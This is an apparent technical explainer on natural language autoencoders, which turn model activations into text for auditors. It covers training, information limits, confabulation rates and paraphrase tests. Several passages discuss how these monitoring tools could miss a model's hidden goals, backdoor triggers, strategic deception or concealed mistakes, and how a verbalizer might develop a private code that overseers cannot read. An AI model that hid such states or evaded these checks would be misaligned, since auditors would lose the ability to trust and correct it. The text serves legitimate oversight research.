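After the warm start, training no longer uses Opus's summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch. The descriptions differ because the verbalizer samples its words at random. The reconstructor then predicts an activation from each description, and the error of each prediction determines how both models change.

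The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The descriptions are the inputs, the original activations are the targets, and each update adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

The verbalizer needs a different method, because its weights affect the error only through its choice of words, and a word can't change by a small amount. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The reward for a description is

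r = −log ‖h − AR(z)‖²

so a smaller error earns a higher reward. For the open models, the researchers use an algorithm called GRPO, which judges each description against the others in its group. Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of the activation at "bank" in the boat sentence. The texts and errors here are invented.

| Description | Error | Reward | Difference from group average |
|---|---|---|---|
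| A boat drifting towards a riverbank | 0.10 | 2.30 | +0.72 |
| A riverside scene, told in the past tense | 0.18 | 1.71 | +0.13 |
| Something moving slowly near water | 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.19 |
| A customer on the way to a bank | 0.40 | 0.92 | −0.66 |

The update makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely. The text about the customer becomes less likely because the reconstructor produces the wrong kind of activation from it.

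The reward applies to the description as a whole. If the best of the four had read "a boat drifting towards a bank of the Danube", the update would have made the mention of the Danube more likely too. Over many activations, repeatedly including a false detail, such as the wrong river, should lower the reward, but only if the detail changes the reconstruction.

Within a step, the verbalizer's reward is computed with the reconstructor held fixed, and the reconstructor's regression doesn't change the verbalizer. Over thousands of steps, though, each adapts to the other. This helps reconstruction, but it could also lead to conventions that only the two models share.

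### What keeps the text readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that two kinds of unhelpful text could in principle score well. The verbalizer could write in a private code, as it did in some runs without a warm start. It could also copy the original passage word for word. The reconstructor started as a copy of the target model, so reading the same passage would put it in much the same state as the target model. An overseer would learn nothing from the copied text because they already have the passage.

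The verbalizer can't copy a whole passage into its description, because the training activations come from passages longer than the 500-token limit on descriptions. It sometimes quotes sentences from the passage exactly, but its descriptions don't become mostly quotation.

Against a private code, the researchers rely on the warm start and on a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If AV₀ is the verbalizer as it was just after the warm start, the penalty is

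β · E_z [log AV(z|h) − log AV₀(z|h)]

with z again drawn from the current verbalizer. The term in brackets is large when the current verbalizer is likely to write a description that the warm-start verbalizer would almost never have written. The constant β sets how much this costs.

Suppose a string of odd symbols lowers the error from 0.18 to 0.15, which raises the reward by log(0.18/0.15), or about 0.18. If the current verbalizer is e²⁰ times as likely to write this string as the warm-start verbalizer was, the term in brackets is 20. With β at 0.01, the string adds 0.20 to the penalty, which is more than the 0.18 gain. An English phrase that lowered the error by the same amount might have a term of only 3 and add 0.03 to the penalty, so training would favour the phrase.

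The penalty doesn't measure whether a description is true. It favours any text that resembles the warm start's, including fluent false statements in the style of Opus's summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the quality of the writing declines steadily over training despite the penalty. They find this unsurprising, since nothing rewards good writing directly.

The logarithm in the reward may be partly responsible. The researchers added it because a few of Gemma-3-27B's activations are far longer than the rest and produced very large errors. They now rescale every activation to the same length, so that reason no longer applies. In informal trials without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on some tests were slightly lower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE. Someone who trains an NLA for human readers might prefer to leave the logarithm out.

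### A description and its source

The NLA paper includes a description of an activation from Claude Opus 4.6, taken at the line break after "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Opus 4.6 then completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier researchers had used this couplet to study planning. The description has five paragraphs, each with its own heading.

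| Heading | Extract from the paragraph | Source text up to the line break |
|---|---|---|
| "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern" | "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick" | He grabs a carrot, but nobody eats it |
| "Informal, playful poetry collection format" | "Foolish poetry!" | No such title |
| "Fragmentary amateur content with varied topics" | "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer." | Nothing similar |
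| "Recognizable joke template" | "A hopping, hungry rabbit" | No rabbit yet |
| "Final token 'rabbit' followed by newline" | "He was a hungry rabbit" | The line ends with "it" |

The warm start clearly influenced the description's format. It has the right number of headed paragraphs, and the last one deals with the end of the text, as the prompt to Opus 4.5 required. Much of the content is wrong if read literally. The verbalizer puts invented phrases in quotation marks and gives the wrong word for the end of the line. But it correctly identifies the text as light verse about a carrot.

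The word "rabbit" appears in nearly every paragraph, although the source text doesn't mention a rabbit and the target model hasn't written the word yet. This is probably because the activation already represents the coming rhyme. But the verbalizer could also have recovered "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation and inferred "rabbit" from them. Reading more descriptions wouldn't show which explanation is right, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by changing the activation.

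### Choice of layer, final scores and cost

Each NLA works on one layer of one model. In the boat example, an NLA for the starting list at "bank" might mention lenders while one for the second layer might not, and both descriptions could be right.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally choose a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and for their main NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 they chose the layer two-thirds of the way through. This is probably a reasonable compromise, since early layers have combined little of the context and the last layers are mostly used to choose the next token. It isn't always the best choice. In one of their tests, the text from an NLA just before a model's midpoint included a planted motive that was missing from the text of an NLA two-thirds of the way through. Some later designs use several layers or pool several positions.

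The finished NLAs in the paper have FVEs of 0.6–0.8. The curves for the two Haiku models are similar, and the curve for Opus 4.6 stays below them throughout. The researchers chose the settings and the amount of training separately for each model, so the difference doesn't show that larger models are harder to describe.

FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps. If going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 adds 0.05, the next 0.05 takes another 2,000 steps, and the one after that takes 4,000. At some point, changing the method becomes more efficient than continuing to train.

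Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100s each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. A company that trains large models can easily afford this, but the method costs more for a frontier model because it requires reinforcement learning on two models of that size at once.

A developer may not have to train a new NLA for every version of a model. Anthropic's researchers usually start their NLAs from an early post-training snapshot of a Claude model, and they report that the results seem to carry over to related versions, although they didn't study this carefully.

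Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in transcripts much longer than this, and the transcripts in production audits are often longer. An auditor has to pick positions, and may miss something the model represents only briefly. The researchers also rule out running an NLA on every token during a model's reinforcement learning. Probes and SAEs might take little enough compute for that.

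### Origins and released models

Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar architecture, called Consistency Lens, in 2023, and Roger advised the NLA project in its early stages. OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons also scored texts by what a model could predict from them. That work used the score only to evaluate the texts, while an NLA uses it to train its verbalizer.

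Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name HyperSteer as the closest precedent for the reconstructor. HyperSteer trains a language model to turn a written prompt into a steering vector, so it also goes from text to activations.

Before the NLA paper came out, Chalnev had independently developed almost the same method, called Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. It also has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning on reconstruction with a KL penalty. The NLA paper differs in some implementation details, and it applies the method to frontier models and tests its use in audits. Since both methods include a warm start and a KL penalty, these are probably hard to do without.

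Outsiders can't run the Claude NLAs, but Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for four open models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues list them with their layers:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 20
- Gemma-3-12B-it, layer 32
- Gemma-3-27B-it, layer 41
- Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, layer 53

kitft reports an FVE of 0.752 for the Qwen NLA on the model's Hugging Face page, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. This figure comes from the NLA's own training data, an even mix of chats and web text, so it could be lower on other material. The mix is another difference from the Claude NLAs, which were trained on few chats. Results from the open NLAs may therefore not apply exactly to the ones Anthropic uses in its audits, especially for conversations.

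Other researchers have begun to share materials, such as *NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)*, a dataset for starting an NLA on another open model.

Neuronpedia offers the Gemma-3-27B and Llama NLAs through a web page and an API, so people can use them without running a model themselves. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Neuronpedia blog).

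Lin and Chanin also tried the Gemma NLA on SAE latents. When they gave the verbalizer a latent's direction in place of an activation, it sometimes wrote a reasonable label, close to the one an ordinary labelling model had produced. They describe the trial as very unscientific and don't know why it works. If it proved reliable, it would be a cheaper way to label a dictionary than running a frontier model on example passages. They also tried the reverse, giving the reconstructor a latent's existing label, but the vector it predicted was almost always very different from the latent's direction. One likely reason is that the reconstructor was trained on descriptions of complete activations, each several paragraphs long, while a latent's label is a few words about a single direction.

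## What theory says a text description can lose

An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The score doesn't show what is in that 30%, but the method's design makes some losses more likely than others, and we can work out several of them without an experiment.

### How much a text can hold

A text may be too small to hold an activation. Suppose the activation has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and the description has at most 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token can carry about 17 bits, so 500 tokens could carry 8,500 bits. But most strings of tokens aren't English. If readable English carries about one bit per character and a token has about four characters, the limit drops to about 2,000 bits. On these assumptions, the activation takes up about 33 times as many bits as the text can carry.

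This ratio is misleading, because a good reconstruction doesn't need every number to 16 bits of precision. The number of bits it does need depends on the FVE and on how many directions share the variance. If n independent directions share it equally and their values follow a bell curve, information theory gives a minimum of

bits = (n/2) · log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

| Directions sharing the variance | FVE 0.7 | FVE 0.9 | FVE 0.99 |
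|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3,560 | 6,800 | 13,610 |
| 1,000 | 870 | 1,660 | 3,320 |
| 100 | 87 | 166 | 332 |

If the variance were spread equally over all 4,096 directions, 2,000 bits would allow an FVE of at most 0.49. The Claude NLAs reach 0.6–0.8, so either a smaller number of directions holds most of the variance in real activations or the descriptions carry more than 2,000 bits. They could easily carry fewer, because the verbalizer samples its words at random, and wording that changes from one sample to the next carries little information about the activation.

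Counting bits also can't show which facts a description includes. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test, takes one bit. A 500-token description has plenty of room for that answer but may still cover only genre and punctuation. So the capacity argument makes exact recovery of an activation implausible, but it doesn't show that any particular fact must be left out.

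### Losses that cost little

The content of a description depends more on how training scores it. If a description never mentions a direction and the reconstructor always predicts its average value, the error rises by that direction's variance. In the earlier example, the NLA had an FVE of 0.7, with a total variance of 0.6 and an error of 0.18. A direction with 0.1% of the total variance has a variance of 0.0006, so losing it raises the error to 0.1806 and lowers the FVE from 0.700 to 0.699.

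Suppose a later layer gives this direction a very large weight, and the model refuses a request whenever the result passes a threshold. The refusal then depends entirely on a direction that barely affects the score. Because the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, mentioning the direction adds only log(0.1806/0.18), or about 0.003. In the earlier example, the KL penalty for an ordinary English phrase was 0.03, about nine times as much, so training would probably drop the direction from the descriptions.

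Signals that are faint whenever they occur are the most likely to be left out, and the argument is weaker for signals that are rare but strong. A direction could also have 0.1% of the variance because it is absent from 999 activations in 1,000 and large in the other one. Its squared length in that activation would be about 0.6, so leaving it out would raise the activation's error from 0.18 to 0.78 and lower the reward by about 1.5. The reward would strongly favour mentioning it, although the verbalizer would have few examples to learn from.

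Faint signals can have large effects in real models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a refinement of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation h would change the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

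J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Multiplying an activation by J and then by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own direction, which on average makes the model more likely to output that token now or later. The researchers approximated each activation as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, and called this sum its J-space component. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. If 25 directions account for 10%, each accounts for 0.4% on average, so omitting one from a description would lower FVE by only about 0.004.

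To compare the small component with the large remainder, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The J-space component of each concept's vector typically held 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers swapped one concept's J-space component for another's, the new concept appeared in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders at the same strength.

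The researchers also used questions with an unstated step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the lens directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space component of the unstated concept produced the answer that matched the new concept in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their normal values, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

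The naming result partly follows from the method, since the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's output. The second result is more informative because the model never outputs the word "spider". Variance is evidently a poor guide to how much a component affects behaviour. NLAs may still keep the J-space component, because it consists of concepts that the model is already disposed to put into words, and these may be the easiest for a verbalizer that began as a copy of the model to describe. But an overseer couldn't tell from FVE alone whether a particular NLA had kept them.

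### One layer and one position

Even a perfect description covers only one activation, while a model's reasoning can extend over many. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and tracked the intermediate results through its layers. 21 reached the top of the lens ranking about 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. An NLA applied two-thirds of the way through would describe an activation from just before any of these numbers reached the top. Its description might mention some of them, but it couldn't show the order in which the model arrived at them.

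A description of the activations at one token can also miss information held at other positions. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far ranked highly in the lens at any one comma. The model could still use the others, because attention can fetch information from earlier positions. So if a description at one token doesn't mention a plan, the model may still be able to get the plan from an earlier token.

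Auditors can describe more positions, and with more NLAs they can describe more layers, but they would still have to work out how one state led to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model carries out.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can also misdescribe what an activation does, even when it reconstructs the activation well. Their example is a description with two clauses. The first says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". They call this an identifying clause because it helps to locate the activation. The second says that the state is "the model deciding to soften bad news". They call this a characterizing clause because it makes a claim about the activation's role.

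Suppose the reconstructor needs only the first clause. Deleting the second would then leave the reconstruction just as accurate. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the predicted activation. An intervention could distinguish the original claim from the false one. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly, a change we would have no reason to expect from the claim about social class.

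Picking out an activation from a set of candidates may not take much information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from Chalnev's method, which closely resembles an NLA, retrieved the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Choosing one item from 1,000 takes only about ten bits, which a few correct words about the topic might supply. Chalnev took the result mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, rather than that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's decoder did.

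Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the case in which the second clause adds nothing is extreme. Activations that lead the model to soften bad news may differ from other activations on apologetic text. If so, the true clause helps the reconstructor predict the right activation, and a false clause can mislead it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that editing a single idea in a description could produce a vector that changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that a word improves the reconstruction score only by moving the prediction closer to the activation, whatever the word claims about the state's role. That seems right for claims about what happens later in the model, because the reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one under study and its training includes no information about what the target model went on to do.

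Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis even when it gives a good reconstruction. They give more weight to recurring themes than to single claims, and confirm their findings by other means, such as steering or inspecting training data. Šekrst and Geld agree with this approach but think it works best for ordinary behaviour, where people need it least, because researchers have several ways to check a hypothesis there. For hidden goals and strategic deception, the only known answers are those that researchers plant in model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a flaw, and production models come with no such answers. Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem for evaluation awareness, where an experiment may confirm that some state responds to tests without confirming that the state is a belief about being tested.

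Researchers can test claims about what a state does in a production model, even without a known correct description to compare against. If, according to a description, a model is concealing a mistake, they can suppress the state and see whether the model starts to admit the mistake. The objection that such claims can't be checked is stronger when several accounts of a state predict the same change in behaviour. A state that represents "this is a test" and one that represents "this prompt looks artificial" might both make a model more cautious, and steering alone wouldn't show which account was right.

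### Conditions for using a description as evidence

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for admitting a description as evidence, which they call independence, reference and stakes.

An independent check must be able to refute the description, and it must be one that the verbalizer's training couldn't have adapted to. Šekrst and Geld take as their standard an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. For an NLA, Šekrst and Geld suggest altering the characterizing clause and reconstructing an activation from each version. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score never supported the clause, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the auditor can steer the target model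 with the difference and see whether it behaves as expected from the clause. The reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer, so the independent evidence comes from the target model's behaviour.

To refer to a state, a description must be about that state as well as caused by it. What the verbalizer writes depends on the activation, but also on the fixed prompt, the warm-start summaries and the KL penalty. A sentence about softening bad news might therefore come more from how Claude Opus 4.5 writes about assistants than from the target model. Šekrst and Geld would put identifying and characterizing clauses in separate fields, so that readers could see which part the reconstruction score supports. This may be hard in practice, because the same clause can do both. For example, "The model suspects a test" makes a claim about the state's role and also helps to distinguish the activation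 from others.

Under the stakes condition, the evidence has to be stronger where acting on a mistake would do more harm. Someone looking for leads may need only a known error rate and the separate fields, while in an audit a characterizing clause should pass an intervention check before an auditor records it. Šekrst and Geld also propose measuring how often a verbalizer makes false claims about the source text, and using that rate as a lower bound on the prior probability of error for claims about the model, which are harder to check. This is a reasonable precaution, but the bound is unproven. Verbalizers might get names and quotations wrong more often than the general direction of a model's reasoning.

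### Text that scores well and explains little

Private codes and copies of the source passage, the two kinds of unhelpful text described earlier, could both score well. The verbalizer could probably produce at least a partial copy, since *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) cites earlier research that partly reconstructed input text from hidden states. The token limit prevents it from copying the long training passages in full, but it could still fit a complete copy of a short prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, with so few tokens, describing the model's processing may improve reconstruction more than quoting does, though they accept that quotation could still dominate with enough optimization.

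Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think that enough training would probably produce a private code, although they haven't seen this happen after a warm start. They look for codes by paraphrasing descriptions and measuring how much the FVE falls, which should expose a code that depends on exact words or their order. But a code could also consist of ordinary sentences with the wrong meanings. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "the model is estimating the reader's social class" for a state that softens bad news. The reconstructor would learn to rebuild that state from the sentence. A paraphrase would keep the false meaning and probably work nearly as well, so the test would miss the code. The KL penalty gives only partial protection, since it doesn't measure whether a description is true.

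### Content that may resist words

Some information might not reach the text, whatever reward is used in training. If a model can't describe its own backdoor trigger, as in the earlier example, a verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model could also be unable to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obvious barrier in their audits. That is only mildly reassuring, because an auditor who missed a trigger for this reason might not know it.

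Gurnee and colleagues found a harmless case of a model using information that it didn't hold in a form it could readily put into words. They gave a model passages with lines of roughly equal length. When they asked it to continue one, it broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and the line break didn't move when they intervened to change any count in the forties to one in the sixties. When they asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The same intervention now changed the answer to 65. This pattern held across 11 passages.

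The model had the count in both cases, but put it into the J-space only when the question required it to. According to Anthropic's summary, most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active J-space directions, scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification stayed close to normal, while accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to almost zero under the strongest suppression. This suggests that a deception the model has to work out afresh would probably pass through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space if training had made the behaviour automatic.

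These results don't set a limit on what an NLA can describe. The Jacobian lens applies one fixed matrix at each layer and returns single tokens, whereas a verbalizer is trained to describe activations. The verbalizer might learn to report a character count that the target model would not put into words at that point, but the reward for this would be small if the count had little effect on the activation. Much of what lies outside the J-space may also be of little interest to an overseer. When Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens directions with SAE latents, the latents outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and other low-level bookkeeping.

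### What text can express that a dictionary can't

Many of these problems also affect sparse autoencoders. They are also trained on reconstruction error, so they can drop a faint direction, and they usually read one layer at a time. Their capacity isn't obviously lower than that of a text description. In the Gemma-2-9B dictionary described earlier, choosing the 114 active latents from about 131,000 takes up to about 1,300 bits, and recording each score to 8 bits adds about 900. The total of about 2,200 bits is close to the estimate for a 500-token English text.

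Text can use those bits to express how concepts relate. A dictionary might have latents for "user", "Russian" and "uncertainty", but a list of the three doesn't show whether the user is uncertain about a Russian word or the model is uncertain whether the user is Russian. A sentence can specify which. It can also describe a combination that isn't in the dictionary, such as a belief about one particular grader.

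Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an NLA may be able to describe information that a model stores nonlinearly. Suppose two numbers in an activation can each be 1 or −1, and the property of interest is whether they match. A linear probe computes w·h + b, which would have to be positive for the matching pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negative for the others, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the two pairs in each group add to zero, so the probe's outputs sum to 2b for both groups. Since 2b can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can detect the property. A sparse dictionary could have a separate latent for each pair, but someone would have to notice what two of those latents had in common. A verbalizer has many nonlinear layers and could in principle write "the two values match".

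The same ability makes a verbalizer's text harder to interpret. If the target model never compares the two numbers, "the two values match" would be true of the activation but irrelevant to anything the model did. Probes and SAEs use much simpler operations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presume they are less able to report structure that isn't in the activation.

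## What reconstruction experiments show about omission and invention

The design of an NLA makes some omissions and inventions likely, but only experiments can show how common they are. In several experiments, researchers change a description or the training that produced it, then measure how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation. If deleting a sentence raises the error, the reconstructor was using that sentence. Researchers can also check whether the sentence was true by comparing it with the source text.

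The results show what the reconstructor uses from a description and how often descriptions misreport the source text. They can't show whether claims about the model's thinking are true, because the source text isn't enough to verify those claims and even a false claim can help the reconstructor.

### Rewording a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for private codes by reordering a description's snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the loss didn't grow over training. FVE fell substantially under two other rewrites, one that removed contradictory claims to make the description coherent and one that condensed it to two or three sentences.

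The French result is probably the strongest evidence against a private code. Translation changes almost every word, so a code based on particular English words would not survive it. Most of what the reconstructor uses must be in the meaning, or in details that translators tend to keep, such as names and numbers. However, a code made of ordinary sentences with the wrong meanings would survive both translation and paraphrase.

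The researchers expected the other two rewrites to lower FVE because both remove information. This is reasonable, but it implies that contradictory claims contain information the reconstructor can use. In the description of the rabbit couplet, one paragraph gives a line of the poem as "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick" and another gives it as "He saw the carrot and quickly grabbed it". Neither matches the source, but the reconstructor may combine them like two rough measurements, which together are more accurate than either one. If this is common, tidying descriptions for human readers will make them less accurate as records of the activation. Removing a similar amount of consistent text would show whether the contradictory claims matter more than their length suggests.

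Kevin Denamganaï ran an independent paraphrase test for *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 60 real chatbot conversations. He had predicted he would find a private code. A model from outside the NLA pair reworded each description, and he measured how far this moved the reconstruction. On his scale, 0 is no movement and 1 is the distance to the reconstruction from another conversation's description. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by only 0.021, while putting the original words in random order moved it by 0.152.

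Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares is in word order, not word choice. But word order carries meaning in ordinary English, so the larger movement doesn't require a private convention. The small size of the movement is more surprising, because a shuffled description no longer shows who did what to whom, and expressing such relations is one of text's main advantages over a list of latents. This NLA's reconstructor may depend mostly on which words are present, but we can't say how much because the scale isn't proportional to the information lost.

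Some failures don't show up in the median. About one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction by more than 0.25, even though a model judge had found no change in meaning, and reading the text didn't show which ones would do this. The rewriting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also came from the same family as the NLA, so the test could miss a convention based on any habits the two share from pretraining.

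### How often descriptions are wrong about the text

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on text similar to pretraining data, such as an article about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each description, judged whether the source text supported them, and classified each as a theme, a named entity or a specific detail. For example, "Content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" is a theme, a mention of a figure called Jungjong is an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail.

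Claims about themes were right more often than the others. Researchers who later trained their own NLAs reported that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. Haiku, which judged the claims, made some mistakes, but they probably don't explain the difference. If it misjudged a tenth of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, the real rates would be about 68%, 23% and 18%. About a third of the claims about themes were still wrong, as were about three quarters of the names and quotations.

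Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For the article on Korean records, one description named a source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the article doesn't mention. A judge has to mark this as false, but someone who took it to mean "something about the records of the Joseon dynasty" would be right. The descriptions also agreed well with the active SAE latents, but this is a looser check, because a latent for Korean history would support a description that names the wrong Korean king.

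The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, while FVE rose. The verbalizer learned to write descriptions that produce better reconstructions, but its individual claims didn't become more accurate. The researchers take the flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. It doesn't reduce confabulation either, so *Faithful Activation Verbalization* adds preference training aimed at false statements.

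These rates come from text resembling pretraining data, but auditors mostly examine conversations and long tool-use sessions. The rates could be higher there because the verbalizer has had less training on such text.

### Claims that appear at several tokens

An auditor can get some idea of which claims to believe by comparing the NLA's descriptions of neighbouring activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims made at the final token also appeared at the nine before it. Claims that appeared repeatedly were more likely to be true.

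To estimate how much repetition might help, we can assume that a true claim has a 60% chance of appearing at another given token and a false claim has a 20% chance. These two figures are invented, but the starting point of 28% is the rate for entities.

| Evidence | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Appears once | 28% |
| Also appears at a second token | 54% |
| Also appears at a third token | 78% |

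Each repetition multiplies the odds by three only if the verbalizer's mistakes at different tokens are independent. They probably aren't, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes all of them. If something in one activation leads the verbalizer to name the wrong king, the next activation may well do the same. Repetition is therefore good at exposing details that the verbalizer made up at random, but it can't expose a systematic error that produces the same claim every time.

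A claim that appears only once may also be true, since the model may have represented something only briefly, such as a discrepancy. An auditor who discards every unrepeated claim will read fewer invented claims but may miss true ones like this.

### Deleting and replacing single claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether false claims in a description help the reconstructor, because if they don't, its error could be used to detect them. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the error rose. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

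A check of this kind is weak, as the earlier sentence "The boat drifted towards the bank" shows. Suppose a description of this sentence has four claims and an error of 0.18. The claims and errors in this example are invented.

| Claim | True of the sentence | Error after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| A boat is moving towards a riverbank | Yes | 0.26 |
| The river is the Danube | No, but related | 0.20 |
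| The text comes from a bread recipe | No, and unrelated | 0.17 |
| The sentence has six words | Yes | 0.18 |

The first three rows follow the pattern the researchers found. The Danube claim is false, but it moves the reconstruction towards rivers, so deleting it makes the reconstruction somewhat worse. The fourth claim, about the word count, is true, but deleting it changes nothing because the activation hardly depends on the number of words. An auditor who kept only the claims that reduced the error would therefore keep the false Danube claim and discard the true word count.

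Šekrst and Geld think the result shows that the reconstructor rewards claims for being close to the context, whether or not they are true. They argue that if the reconstruction error measured truth, all false claims would affect it equally, whether or not they were related to the text. On their view, true claims do best only because they are usually the closest. They add that if training discouraged false claims, the rate of false claims should have fallen, and it didn't. The first argument is less persuasive than the second because accuracy comes in degrees. Naming the wrong Joseon king is a smaller error than calling the article a recipe, so a measure of accuracy might well rank the claims in the same order.

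Deletion also underestimates the importance of claims that a description repeats. The couplet description mentions a rabbit in nearly every paragraph, so removing one mention might barely change the error, even though the reconstructor relies heavily on the word. When deleting a claim has little effect, the claim may be useless, or it may be so important that the verbalizer repeated it elsewhere.

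Denamganaï replaced claims instead of deleting them, using a model to change one claim in a description and leave nearly every other word the same. In one case, the model changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a conversation about trademark compliance. He then compared how close each version's reconstruction was to the real activation. The original description gave the closer reconstruction 60.2% of the time over 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. When the alternative was a description of a different conversation, the original gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons.

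The angles between the vectors explain much of this difference. The reconstructor's predictions were typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word moved the prediction by about 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is accurate enough for angles of this size, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

This is an increase of 0.06 degrees, the same as the average Denamganaï measured for a false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much. An auditor who chose the description with the lower error would often pick a false one in the verbalizer's own words over a true paraphrase.

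The original claim still had a slight advantage over fluent false claims. Denamganaï had expected these to be harder for the reconstructor to tell from the original than mechanical word swaps, but the original beat six kinds of mechanical swap only 48–51% of the time. The reconstructor therefore seems to respond slightly to a claim's meaning, as well as to the number of words changed.

The figure of 60.2% could be misleading in either direction. Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. If a description named the wrong company and the edit replaced it with another wrong company, neither version should be expected to score higher. Such cases could be common, because NLAs often get details wrong, and they would pull the result towards 50%. But a person reading only the description would have less information than the comparison used, because it relied on the real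 activation, which a human reader can't interpret, and the NLA's own reconstructor, which shares any conventions the verbalizer has. The experiment also used a single NLA and one position per conversation, and every altered claim was about the conversation, not the model's plans or beliefs.

### The importance of the last token

Reconstruction depends more on the last part of a description than on the rest. *some observations about nla explanations* covers 40,000 descriptions from the released Gemma-3-12B NLA, half from web-style text and half from chats. Nearly all have three short parts. The first describes the kind of document, the second quotes and explains the nearby text, and the third describes the final token, where the activation comes from. The prompt for the warm-start summaries specified this arrangement. Removing the third part raised the reconstruction error much more than removing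 the first two together, which raised it only a little.

The error also tended to be low when the final token was a complete word and high when it was a space or a punctuation mark. The post suggests that a word like "rhythmic" largely determines what the model is processing at that point, whereas a space can occur in almost any context. The word alone therefore gives the reconstructor a lot of information about the activation.

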